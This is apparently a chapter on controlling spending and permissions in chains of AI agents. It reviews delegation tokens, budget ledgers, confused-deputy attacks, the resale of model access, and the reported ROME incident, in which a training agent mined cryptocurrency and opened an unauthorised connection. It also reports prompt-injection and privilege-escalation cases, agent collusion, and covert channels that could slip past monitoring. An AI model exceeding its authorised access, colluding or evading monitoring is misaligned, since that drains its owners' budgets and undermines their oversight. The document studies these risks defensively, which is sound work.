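Delegation means handing a task to another agent, along with some of the permissions or budget for it. Suppose the repair agent asks a second agent to look up an error message. The second agent needs to search the web, but it doesn't need the company's source code or the full $50.

*AIP* (Prakash 2026) describes a protocol for passing permissions along a chain of agents. In one example, a user's system signs a token that lets a coordinating agent search the web and send email for 30 minutes and spend up to $5. To delegate some research to a specialist agent, the coordinator adds a second signed block to the token. This block allows only searches, lowers the spending limit to $1 and states the purpose, a query about climate policy. The specialist presents the whole token to a search service, which checks every signature and confirms that no block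 is broader than the one before it. The service would reject the token if the specialist raised its limit to $2 or added email back.

The coordinator can narrow the token without contacting the original issuer, and the service can check it without approval from a central server. The protocol is therefore fast, adding about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call in Prakash's tests on a single computer.

Suppose a parent agent has a token that allows 50 cents of spending, and it issues a 50-cent token to each of two children. Both tokens pass every check because neither exceeds the parent's limit. If each child then spends 50 cents, the company owes a dollar, though it authorised only 50 cents. Prakash's protocol allows three levels of delegation by default. If every agent passed its full limit to two others, the 14 descendants (2 + 4 + 8) could spend $7 between them.

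Narrowing permissions does not protect a budget, because spending uses up money, while most permissions can be used repeatedly. If two agents may both search the web, one agent's search takes nothing away from the other. Zhu and Wang (2026) write in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that with money, "both children may spend the last dollar."

The limit in Prakash's token is a fixed ceiling that a child agent's limit may not exceed. Prakash says the protocol provides only this ceiling, not a running balance that falls with every payment. The service checks that the declared limit is not negative, but whoever runs the agents has to add up what they spend. If nobody does, even a single child agent with a 50-cent token could make ten calls at 10 cents each.

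Prakash tested the protocol against six kinds of attack it was designed to prevent, such as forging a token, reusing an expired one or calling a tool that nobody had delegated. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, 100 of each kind. But none of the tests involved two valid tokens drawing on the same money.

German camp notes prevented double spending without any records. A prisoner who gave a friend a ten-mark note no longer had it, so the note could buy ten marks' worth of goods only once, however many people it passed through. An agent that sends a permission token to another agent still has a copy of the data, so without records both could spend the full limit.

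### The conservation rule

To keep delegated spending within the original limit, a payment system has to make budgets behave more like banknotes. Whatever a parent gives to a child must come out of the parent's own balance. At every moment, the following rule should then hold:

money spent + money held by the parent + money held by the children = original grant

The table shows a parent that starts with 50 cents and gives 20 cents to each of two children.

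| Event | Parent holds | Child A holds | Child B holds | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent receives its grant | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| It gives each child 20 cents | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Child A spends 15 cents | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Child A returns what is left | 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Child B spends 20 cents | 15 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 50 |

In the earlier example, the parent gave out two 50-cent limits without reducing its own. The limits therefore totaled $1.50 before any agent had spent anything. A ledger that applied the rule would have blocked the second token.

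### Budgets that programs cannot copy

Instead of dividing the money, a parent could let its children draw on one shared balance. This also satisfies the rule if the program updates the balance correctly, but it is easy to get the updates wrong when agents work at the same time.

Khan demonstrated the error with three child agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Before calling a model, each child's program checked that at least 31 units remained, a cautious estimate of the call's price. Each call actually cost 23 units. All three programs checked the balance before any had recorded a payment, so each found the full 60 units available, and together they spent 69.

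Khan compared this with two ways of preventing it. In the first, a lock let only one child at a time check the balance and reserve money. In the second, the parent split the budget equally before the children started.

| Arrangement | Budget | Children allowed to call the model | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
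| Equal split | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Both remedies prevented overspending but left units unused. With the lock, the first child reserved 31 units, and the program refused the other two because only 29 remained. The first call used only 23, so there would have been enough for another. With the 60-unit split, each child had 20 units, which was too few to start.

Each arrangement gave the same result in all 30 of its runs. Khan had set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so the 30 runs are hardly stronger evidence than one. They show how the error happens but not how often it happens in practice.

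Khan's catalogue of budget overruns suggests that programmers do make this mistake. It draws on 110 public bug reports from 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026, of which 63 are confirmed overruns and 47 describe missing budget controls or similar gaps. Eleven of the reports mainly concern delegation to several agents, and 27 concern steps that kept retrying. These counts are rough, since two people who classified the causes separately agreed only moderately. The largest reported loss was about $2,150.

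Khan had chosen those projects partly for their complaints about cost, so a second search covered 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to budgets. It found relevant reports in 12 of them. The problem is therefore less likely to be confined to a few badly written programs, although only one person classified the second set.

Khan's own remedy is a budget type for the programming language Rust. In Rust, passing a value to another part of a program normally means giving it up, and the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects any later attempt to use it. Khan's type also forbids copying. If a programmer splits a 50-cent budget into 30 and 20 cents, the program can no longer use the original 50 cents. A programmer who tries to give the same budget to two child agents gets an error before the program runs.

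The Rust type means that nobody has to remember the lock, but it doesn't make the spending limit any stricter. A Python program with a correct lock also never overspent, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter did just as well. The Rust type would currently help few people, because none of the 21 projects is written in Rust and the compiler's protection ends when a budget is sent to another company's computer.

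A budget type also cannot determine what a model call will cost before the model has answered. Khan's program therefore reserves a cautious estimate and returns the unspent part afterwards. In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for building agents, the program had 5 cents for 40 tasks. It completed 22 and refused 18, spending 4.04 cents. The reservations averaged more than five times the actual cost, so the program started refusing tasks while it still had almost a cent left. Models that reason at length before answering are even harder to budget for, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that exceeds the output limit the customer set.

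*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies a similar idea to Python, where the compiler offers no such protection. It describes a library that checks an agent's actions while the agent runs. A programmer can limit an agent to, say, 50,000 text tokens and 10 tool calls. When that agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. The child must also have a limit on anything that is limited for its parent.

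Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50 cents could give a child minus 50 cents, which raised the parent's balance to a dollar. The two balances still added up to 50 cents, so the conservation rule held, but the parent could now spend twice its grant. The rule must therefore also forbid negative balances. Version 0.0.3 also kept running after an agent had used up its dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4.

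Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether customer-service agents would change an airline booking without a clear "yes" from a simulated customer who was pressing them to hurry. An ordinary agent using GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 tasks, although its instructions forbade it. The Concordat agent never did, because the library withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer's message contained a "yes". That result was guaranteed, since Sikaroudi used the same test of a "yes" to control the tools and to count violations. The ordinary agent's 13 failures are the more useful finding. Although the experiments did not test budgets, these failures suggest that a spending limit written only into an agent's instructions would be unreliable too.

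### Six ceilings for a chain of agents

Money is only one of the things that a company might want to ration. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each chain of agents six ceilings:

- how many times agents may hand a task on
- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agents' actions could do
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data they may use
- how far they may combine actions across different domains
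- the cost of computing

Every tool call has to pass through a gateway, software that keeps count and refuses calls that would exceed a ceiling. Ceilings can fall as work passes between agents but never rise. By default, each handoff cuts the blast-radius ceiling by 30%, so if the first agent's ceiling is 1, the second's is 0.7 and the third's is 0.49. Muruaga's illustrative blast-radius scores are 0.78 for sending an email outside the company and 0.40 for changing a shared team document. The second agent could therefore no longer send the email, but the third could still change the document.

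A child also inherits its parent's spending so far. If the parent has spent 20 cents out of 50, the child can spend at most 30. This prevents a parent from using up its budget and then passing the full amount to a child, which a simple ceiling would allow.

But if the parent has two children, each could start with 30 cents left, and the total could reach 80 cents. Muruaga proves that a child's possible blast radius is never greater than its parent's, but the proof applies to each child separately and doesn't limit what several children do together. To enforce the conservation rule, the gateway would need to keep one spending total for all the agents working on the task.

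Muruaga ran 99 tests on chains with two to eight handoffs, including attempts to exceed a budget, and every test gave the expected result. In another test, the gateway blocked a third money transfer when the budget allowed only two. Muruaga designed all these tests, so they are better evidence that the software follows its rules than that the rules would withstand a determined outsider.

### Payments that go through after a refund

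Even if the parent splits a budget correctly, the agents can overspend it when a message gets lost. Suppose a company allows two paid calls, and the parent gives one to child A and one to child B. B makes its call. A sends its request but gets no reply. The parent eventually assumes that A has failed, takes back A's call and gives it to B, which uses it. Then A's original request goes through, and the agents have made three paid calls when the company allowed two.

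Zhu and Wang use this example to show that a correct division of the budget isn't enough. No waiting period would be long enough to solve the problem, because the parent cannot distinguish a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. Their solution is to keep the money set aside until the outcome is certain. This requires a longer version of the conservation rule:

available + in transit + reserved + awaiting an outcome + spent + written off = original grant

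When A sends its request, the ledger moves the money from "reserved" to "awaiting an outcome". It stays there even if A crashes. The ledger can release it only after receiving a signed receipt, or signed proof that the request had no effect and can no longer have one. If neither arrives, an administrator can write the money off, but nobody can spend it again. This rule prevents the system from spending the same money twice, but it can leave some money unusable.

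Zhu and Wang also prove a limit that applies to any such system. Suppose two agents share one remaining cent and the network between them fails. If each can spend the cent without consulting the other, they may both spend it. The company has to decide beforehand which agent owns the cent, or accept that neither can use it until the connection returns. A service can check Prakash's tokens quickly because it doesn't have to ask a central server, but for the same reason the tokens can't prevent two child agents from spending the same money.

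To test the design, Zhu and Wang had software explore every possible sequence of events in a simplified version with two units of money and two agents. None of the 16,592 situations it reached broke the rule. They then ran a working ledger and payment gateway through ten test cases, killing a process nine times at awkward moments, and the accounts stayed correct. When they changed the design to give refunds after a timeout, their checks caught the resulting overspending.

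These tests used scripted events instead of AI models, which is reasonable for testing a ledger. A more important gap is that the working version did not transfer money between separate ledgers, which agents at different companies would need to do. The proofs also assume that agents can reach paid services only through the gateway. An agent that found an ordinary API key could spend money without the ledger recording it.

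### Permitted calls for the wrong purpose

With exact accounts, a company can ensure that its agents together spend no more than 50 cents, but not that they spend it on the repair. A service that receives a permission token can check the tool, the payee, the amount and the expiry date. If a child of the repair agent asks the coding model to write a program for another project, the service accepts the request because the tool and the payee are correct, the price is within the budget and the token hasn't expired.

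Prakash's protocol requires every agent that passes on a task to state a reason, and it rejects a token if the reason is blank. But it does not compare the reason with what the agent then does, so an agent could write "research on climate policy" and search for anything. Prakash lists misuse within the permitted scope among the problems the protocol does not address. The stated reasons are still useful to somebody who investigates later.

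In Muruaga's design, the user or company declares before a task starts which kinds of action the task needs and which resources it may touch, and the gateway compares each tool call with that declaration. Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To imitate an agent that an attacker fully controlled, the test software inserted a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The checks reduced the success rate of destructive attacks, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

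Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the real task. For example, if the task allows the agent to write to a calendar, the gateway can't distinguish a useful appointment from an attacker's. In InjecAgent, another set of tests, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action got through. The checks also reduced the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve risky actions.

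This kind of check works best when a task needs only a few kinds of action. A bookkeeping agent that reads invoices doesn't need to delete files. The repair agent is much harder to restrict, because it has to read files, write programs and run them, and it would do the same things if it were working on something else.

### The confused deputy

An agent with a small budget might also get a better-funded agent to pay. Computer scientists call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, after a "nearly true" story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. A customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

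The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, although the customer had chosen the file.

Budgets can cause the same confusion. Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent with $500 to spend on rented processors. The repair agent's $50 credit pays only for calls to a coding model, so it can't rent a processor itself. It tells the purchasing agent that it needs an H100 for twenty hours to test the repair. At the March 2026 price, this costs $56. The purchasing agent pays, and the repair agent can now run any program on the H100.

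All the accounts are correct. The purchasing agent's balance falls from $500 to $444, the ledger records $56 as spent, and the total is still $500. The supplier receives a valid token from an agent that has permission to rent processors. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of failure as one in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

This can happen even if the repair agent isn't trying to cheat. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read, and the finance agent pays.

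AI models may be especially easy to confuse in this way. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which followed fixed rules, an AI agent decides what to do partly from the text it receives, which can include a stranger's email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) showed that a search agent with no access to a smart lock could get a front door opened by asking the agent that controlled the lock.

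The usual remedy is to make the deputy act with the permissions of whoever made the request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database but the employee can't, so the agent should refuse. Similarly, a purchase should go ahead only if both the requester's and the deputy's budgets allow it. The repair agent has no budget for processors, so the gateway would block the $56 rental.

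For this to work, each request has to include the requester's limits. Prakash's chained tokens can carry them, because each agent adds a block to the token it received. But the purchasing agent also has its own token with wider permissions and might present that instead. The gateway would have to identify which request led to the purchase, and it can't always determine that from an agent that read a dozen messages before deciding what to buy.

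### Favours between agents

Agents could also help each other without giving anyone access to a larger budget. Suppose the repair agent has finished its work with $18 of coding credit left, while a market-research agent has money for web searches but none for coding. The repair agent spends $5 on model calls to write a program for the research agent. In return, the research agent runs 500 searches for the repair agent, which also cost $5 at OpenAI's September 2026 price.

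No agent has transferred credit to another, and each has paid only for services it had permission to use. Yet the repair agent has obtained searches that its credit could not buy. Many such swaps would be harmless, like most of the barter in prisoners' huts. They matter when one agent can supply something that the company deliberately withheld from another. Selling the program to an outsider would bring in ordinary money, but agents inside the company can swap without using any.

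Researchers have begun to study how AI agents trade, mostly in artificial markets. In *BLAST* (2026), agents traded digital rights to use radio frequencies. In one set of auctions, agents built on language models completed 84 trades, while simpler programs that followed fixed formulas completed 25. Under a different auction rule, the figures were 54 and 22. Despite the additional trades, the gains in efficiency were mixed.

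Agents that trade more don't necessarily trade well. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economics experiments with AI agents in place of people. In the human versions, prices tend to settle at a level that lets most of the worthwhile trades happen. The agents' prices settled more slowly or not at all, and their behaviour differed considerably between model families. These results give a company only limited comfort, because two agents can swap a program for some searches without an efficient market, as long as each prefers what it gets to what it gives.

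In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI agents traded lots of metal that sellers valued at $80 and buyers at $100. At a price of $90, each side gains $10, while at $98 the seller gains $18 and the buyer $2. The sellers could message one another each round, which gave them a chance to agree to keep prices high. Mixing different models among the sellers did not always make collusion less likely, so a company can't rely on this to keep its own agents from colluding.

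*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) placed agents in competitive games and offered them secret tools for colluding. In one game, two agents repeatedly attacked two others over 25 turns. They sometimes waited beside an apple to attack their rivals instead of picking it up, so their alliance left them with fewer resources in the short run. The researchers also searched the agents' explanations for signs of reciprocity, such as remarks that others might get a similar offer later.

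These experiments show that agents can trade and form alliances when researchers give them a market or a tool for it. They are weaker evidence that agents would start exchanging favours on their own to get around a restricted budget.

If agents did exchange favours, a company might have trouble noticing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, observes that agents can coordinate in ordinary language, whereas older trading programs needed an explicit protocol. A message such as "Could you check these 500 pages for me?" might be part of a swap or a normal request for help. To tell which, somebody would have to compare the request with both agents' tasks, and a ledger of payments doesn't contain enough information for that.

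## The resale of access to AI models

The credit a company gives its repair agent for model calls is already restricted by the provider. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) forbid customers to transfer or sell credits, and only the account holder may use them. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) also ban gifts and trades, and a customer who attempts one can lose the credits and the account. Anthropic gives no refunds, and OpenAI gives them only where the law requires it. Credits from either company normally expire after a year.

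On paper, these rules are stricter than those on camp money, since British prisoners in Germany could eventually send their unspent pay home.

OpenAI also restricts each credit to the service for which it was issued. Students who verify their status, for example, receive 2,500 credits, worth $100, for the company's coding agent Codex. They can spend these credits only on Codex, but can use them for more than one project.

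The ban on gifts has an official exception. OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT* explains how an eligible customer can buy credits for somebody else, who claims them through a one-time link. The customer has to buy new credits because they still can't transfer ones they already have. OpenAI therefore gains a sale from each gift, whereas it might lose one if customers could give away existing credits.

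When credits expire without a refund, even honest customers have a reason to sell access. In *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer reports losing more than $1,000 in expired credits. The support team replied that it does not warn customers before credits expire and could not restore the lost ones. Just before the deadline, this customer would have been better off selling the use of the credits at almost any price.

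A company can give each project its own key and spending limit, and a prepaid balance also caps what a thief can spend. But Anthropic lets customers top up their balance automatically, and it bills some organisations monthly in arrears. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many providers do not limit how much an account can use. In cases it has handled, resellers had the stolen keys within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims contained the theft.

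### Transfer stations

Much of the resale trade serves developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the intermediaries, known as transfer stations. A developer's software sends a request to the station, which forwards it to Anthropic from one of the station's own accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic charges the station's account, and the developer pays the station in yuan.

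Stations usually charge one yuan, roughly 14 cents, for access that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Some charge a tenth or even a twentieth of the official price.

In April 2026 the White House described accounts used to resell access mainly as a way for Chinese organisations to copy American models by training their own on the answers. Anthropic had reported in February that a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian argues that both the White House and Anthropic misread a much larger market, whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary tech workers.

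Hardly anyone handles every part of the trade. Some people sell accounts, others run stations, and smaller resellers buy access from the stations and resell it on shopping sites. Anthropic can close a station's accounts, but the suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours.

A reseller who had paid full price for credits could not sell them at a tenth of it. Qian lists several cheaper sources:

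- free credit for new accounts, worth $5 each at Anthropic
- allowances that other customers have not used
- discounts meant for companies and universities
- $200 subscriptions, which a station divides among several people
- accounts that somebody bought with stolen or fraudulent cards

It is unclear how much of the supply comes from stolen cards, but free credit clearly matters to some sellers. Okta, a login software company, examined two resellers in 2026. One said on its website that it pooled accounts holding free credit, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon's cloud service, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. The other claimed to use credits for start-ups, which at Google can be worth up to $350,000.

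Both resellers had accidentally exposed their customer numbers. The first had 881 users and counted 872 of them as active. Since so few were inactive, "active" may mean only that an account was open. The second had fewer than 1,000 users.

Some stations sell their own credits, according to Unit 42. Customers who buy these credits get around Anthropic's scrip, but they now hold scrip from a much less reliable issuer, and nobody will redeem it if the station disappears.

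A station can also keep every request and answer that passes through it, including source code and the decisions behind it, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that stations offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian could not verify how often stations sell them.

### Acting for somebody else

A transfer station can sell access without transferring any credits, by spending the credits in its own accounts on other people's questions. It needs no help from anyone at Anthropic, whereas a household that sells food benefits usually needs a dishonest shopkeeper.

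Computer scientists have long studied this problem in research on capabilities. A capability is a reference to a resource, such as a file or a service, that also gives its holder the right to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* that a program can give a capability to another program only if it has a way to reach that program. They were replying to researchers who had claimed that capabilities could never confine a program, because any program that held one could give it to another.

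In their example, a program called Alice has access to a program called Carol and wants to share it with a third program, Bob. To do so, Alice has to send Bob a message, and in the systems they describe she can do that only if she also holds a capability for Bob. Anyone who distrusts Bob can withhold that capability from her. More generally, no group of programs can pass a capability to Bob unless a path already leads from the group to him.

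An API key lacks this protection. Miller and colleagues contrast their systems with a model that treats capabilities like door keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. They accept that such capabilities cannot confine a program.

Transfer stations would still work even if nobody could copy an API key, because a station never has to hand over its key. Miller and Shapiro's paper *Paradigm Regained* explains this by distinguishing permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, Alice can still send Bob copies of the text. Bob then has the authority to read the file, with Alice as his proxy, even though he still has no permission to read it.

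A rule against transferring credits limits permission, and a transfer station sells authority. (The station is not a confused deputy, since its operator knows that the requests come from other people.)

Capability systems use the same arrangement for an honest purpose. Miller and colleagues suggest that Alice give Bob a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages to Carol, if she wants to be able to withdraw his access to Carol later. Bob can use the forwarder as if it were Carol until Alice switches it off. A transfer station is also a forwarder, which passes a customer's messages to the AI model.

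An agent can act for an outsider in this way only if they can communicate. Suppose the repair agent has $40 of credit left, enough for 125 calls at 32 cents each. If it could exchange messages with strangers and receive payment, it could sell the answers for 20 cents each and collect $25. The provider would see only the agent's account paying for permitted calls.

Cutting off all communication would prevent this, but the agent has to read fault reports and deliver repaired software. If members of the public can write the reports and download the software, they could put a question in a report and read the answer in a code comment. Reviewing each change before release is practical for a few repairs a day but not for thousands of messages, and a reviewer might miss a hidden answer. Even cutting off the agent's ordinary channels would not necessarily stop every message, because it might still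 have covert channels, which Miller and Shapiro leave out of their analysis.

They also point out that what a program can bring about depends partly on how it behaves. A simple program that formats invoices and can send email won't answer a stranger's questions, but an AI agent might.

### What the discount measures

When someone resells a credit bought at full price, the discount roughly shows how well the restriction works. In the earlier example, an outsider paid $25 for the use of credits that had cost $40. The $15 difference reflects the trouble and risk of breaking the rules, and it would probably grow if the provider enforced them better.

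A 90% discount does not show how well Anthropic's restrictions work, because most resellers did not pay the official price to begin with. By the reasoning above, the discount would suggest that the restrictions work very well, but one could just as easily conclude that they barely work, since outsiders can get access so cheaply.

Suppose competition leaves stations with almost no profit. For each dollar of access at the official price, a station then charges roughly

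*p* = *a* + *e* − *d*

where *a* is what the station paid for the access, *e* is what it spends on avoiding bans, and *d* is what it earns from its customers' data. The table shows three imaginary stations, with all figures in cents.

| Station | Cost of access (*a*) | Cost of avoiding bans (*e*) | Income from data (*d*) | Price (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses stolen accounts | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
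| Divides subscriptions and sells logs | 25 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Secretly supplies a cheaper model | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

All three stations charge 10 cents, but the first spends five times as much as the third on avoiding bans. The third station's customers never reach the model they think they are paying for, so the station has not leaked any access to that model.

Qian reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 resale services and found this kind of substitution to be widespread. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 through the official service.

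Subscriptions also distort the comparison because their price is flat. If a $200 subscription allowed $2,000 worth of calls at the per-token rate, a station could divide it among several customers and break even at 10 cents on the dollar. That discount would come from the provider's pricing rather than from theft.

Customers can also save less than the advertised discount. Stations often switch between accounts, so customers lose the lower rate for cached input. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a call that reads 30,000 cached tokens and writes 2,000 costs 8.6 cents. Without the cache, a station charging a tenth of the standard rates would charge 3.2 cents for the same call, a saving of 63% instead of 90%.

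Even an accurate price would not show how much access reaches outsiders. Officials estimated illegal sales of food benefits by investigating shops, but no comparable estimate appears to exist for model access. Unit 42 reports that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day, whereas the two resellers Okta examined had fewer than 1,000 users each. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, describes the criminal market for AI as volatile, with many short-lived or deceptive services, so advertisements may be a poor guide to its size.

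### Identity checks, usage limits and monitoring

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. It now also verifies some businesses, which must give their registration number.

Identity checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account. Qian mentions a black market in iris scans, collected for a different company's identity scheme, where each scan sold for under $30. Suppose a verified Claude account cost a reseller $30, and the reseller sold access at a tenth of the official price. An account used only for its $5 of free credit would bring in 50 cents and lose $29.50. But an account that could make $2,000 worth of calls before Anthropic closed it would bring in $200.

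Usage limits would make the second account less profitable. If Anthropic allowed new accounts only $100 worth of calls in their first month, and closed most resale accounts within that month, each account would bring in $10. The reseller would have to triple the price to 30 cents on the dollar to cover the cost of the account. But an honest new customer with a large job would have to wait or persuade Anthropic to raise the limit.

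Shorter-lived keys would make theft less profitable because a thief could resell them only briefly. Okta calls static API keys "the currency of the gray market" and recommends replacing them with credentials that expire soon after use begins. A station with its own account, however, could keep requesting new ones. Okta also recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a physical device, and has not seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells support for passkeys, and fraudsters may not have needed to defeat them while so many services accept a password.

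An identity check shows who holds an account but not whose requests it sends, so a provider has to examine the requests to find out. Anthropic's Clio system searches for patterns across conversations and accounts, and it helped the company find and ban a network producing search-engine spam. A resold account might look like a single developer working on forty unrelated programs day and night.

An honest business can look much like an unauthorized reseller. Many companies buy API access so that their apps can answer customers' questions, and legitimate intermediaries forward requests under agreements with providers. Anthropic therefore can't simply ban forwarding. A company monitoring its own repair agent has an easier task, because that agent has no reason to answer questions for strangers.

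Resale also weakens bans on dangerous users, because a banned attacker may be able to return through a transfer station the same day. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* for CyberScoop, quotes the centre's officials as saying that attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

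The officials did not say how many attacks relied on resellers. Attackers can run open models on their own computers, where no provider can check their identity or close their account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that these models are approaching those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in hacking ability. Stricter checks might therefore lead some attackers to switch to open models rather than stop attacking.

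The checks also burden honest users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that when the company changed its privacy policy in the summer, a spokesman told reporters that the new ID requirement applied to a small group of flagged users and gave them a chance to appeal.

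Users who take Anthropic's ID check have to trust Persona, the company that runs it and holds their ID images and selfies. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page does not say how long Persona keeps them.

Some of the people harmed may never have used Claude. Qian reports, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for resellers. Criminals can later use the same faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the people who sold them are left with the legal consequences.

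## The ROME incident: computing power turned into cryptocurrency

Unlike an agent that sells model calls, an agent that controls a processor may be able to earn money without a customer. In December 2025, researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an agent in their training system had used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Their account takes up two paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report on an AI model called ROME.

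### How the team found the mining

ROME is mainly a coding agent. The team built it on Qwen3, one of Alibaba's own models. ROME solved 57.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test drawn from bugs in real software projects.

ROME's last training stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. An attempt earned a reward only if the resulting program passed every test. Each attempt took place in a sandbox with its own network access rules, and the system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

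Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network rule. But the violations kept happening at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and according to the logs, the agent started the actions that led to it.

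The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. In one case it had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent's instructions did not include any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

Afterwards the researchers searched the logs of the whole dataset for unsafe behaviour and created new training examples. They hid hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and supplied solutions that avoided the hazards. They give no figures showing whether this made the mining less common. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* both report that the team also tightened its restrictions on the model, but the team's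 own account of its response describes only the new training data.

### A side effect or a plan

The team called the events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret because an instrumental action is a means to an end, while a side effect need not serve any purpose.

When the story reached the press in March 2026, some writers gave their own accounts of the agent's reasoning. Oramas wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (2026) that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* quoted a commentator who thought the AI had "figured out that compute = money". The team reported no such reasoning and quoted nothing from the agent's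 logs. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) was more cautious about what had happened, but linked it to the old worry that powerful AI systems would seek resources whatever their goals.

Live Science came closer to the team's account when it called the mining a side effect of training, but it also suggested that the agent mined to get a high score. Mining would not have raised its score directly, because the agent was rewarded only for passing the tests.

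Training could still have encouraged mining by accident. If an agent repairs a program but also starts an unrelated one, and the repair passes its tests, training may reinforce both actions. ROME's training method divided each attempt into shorter segments to identify more precisely which actions contributed to success. This should make such accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out. The team didn't report testing this explanation.

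Someone other than the agent may have been behind the mining. In *sfv's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one reader suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. Some of the reported activity would have been more useful to an outside intruder than to an agent already running on Alibaba's servers. This explanation is consistent with the logs, since the agent would still have given the command that installed the package. Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team ruled out manipulation, a stronger claim than any in the team's own account. Malicious add-ons for agents do exist. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, describes a warning from China's cybersecurity agency about add-ons that trick users into running mining software.

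It is also uncertain which model did the mining. A reader in another LessWrong discussion, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, noticed that the team described the incident in its chapter on preparing data, before the chapter on training. Larger models, including Claude and a much bigger Qwen model, had produced some of that data by attempting tasks, so one of them could have been responsible. The team's references to reinforcement learning suggest it was ROME, but the team describes the model only as "the agent" in its account of the incident.

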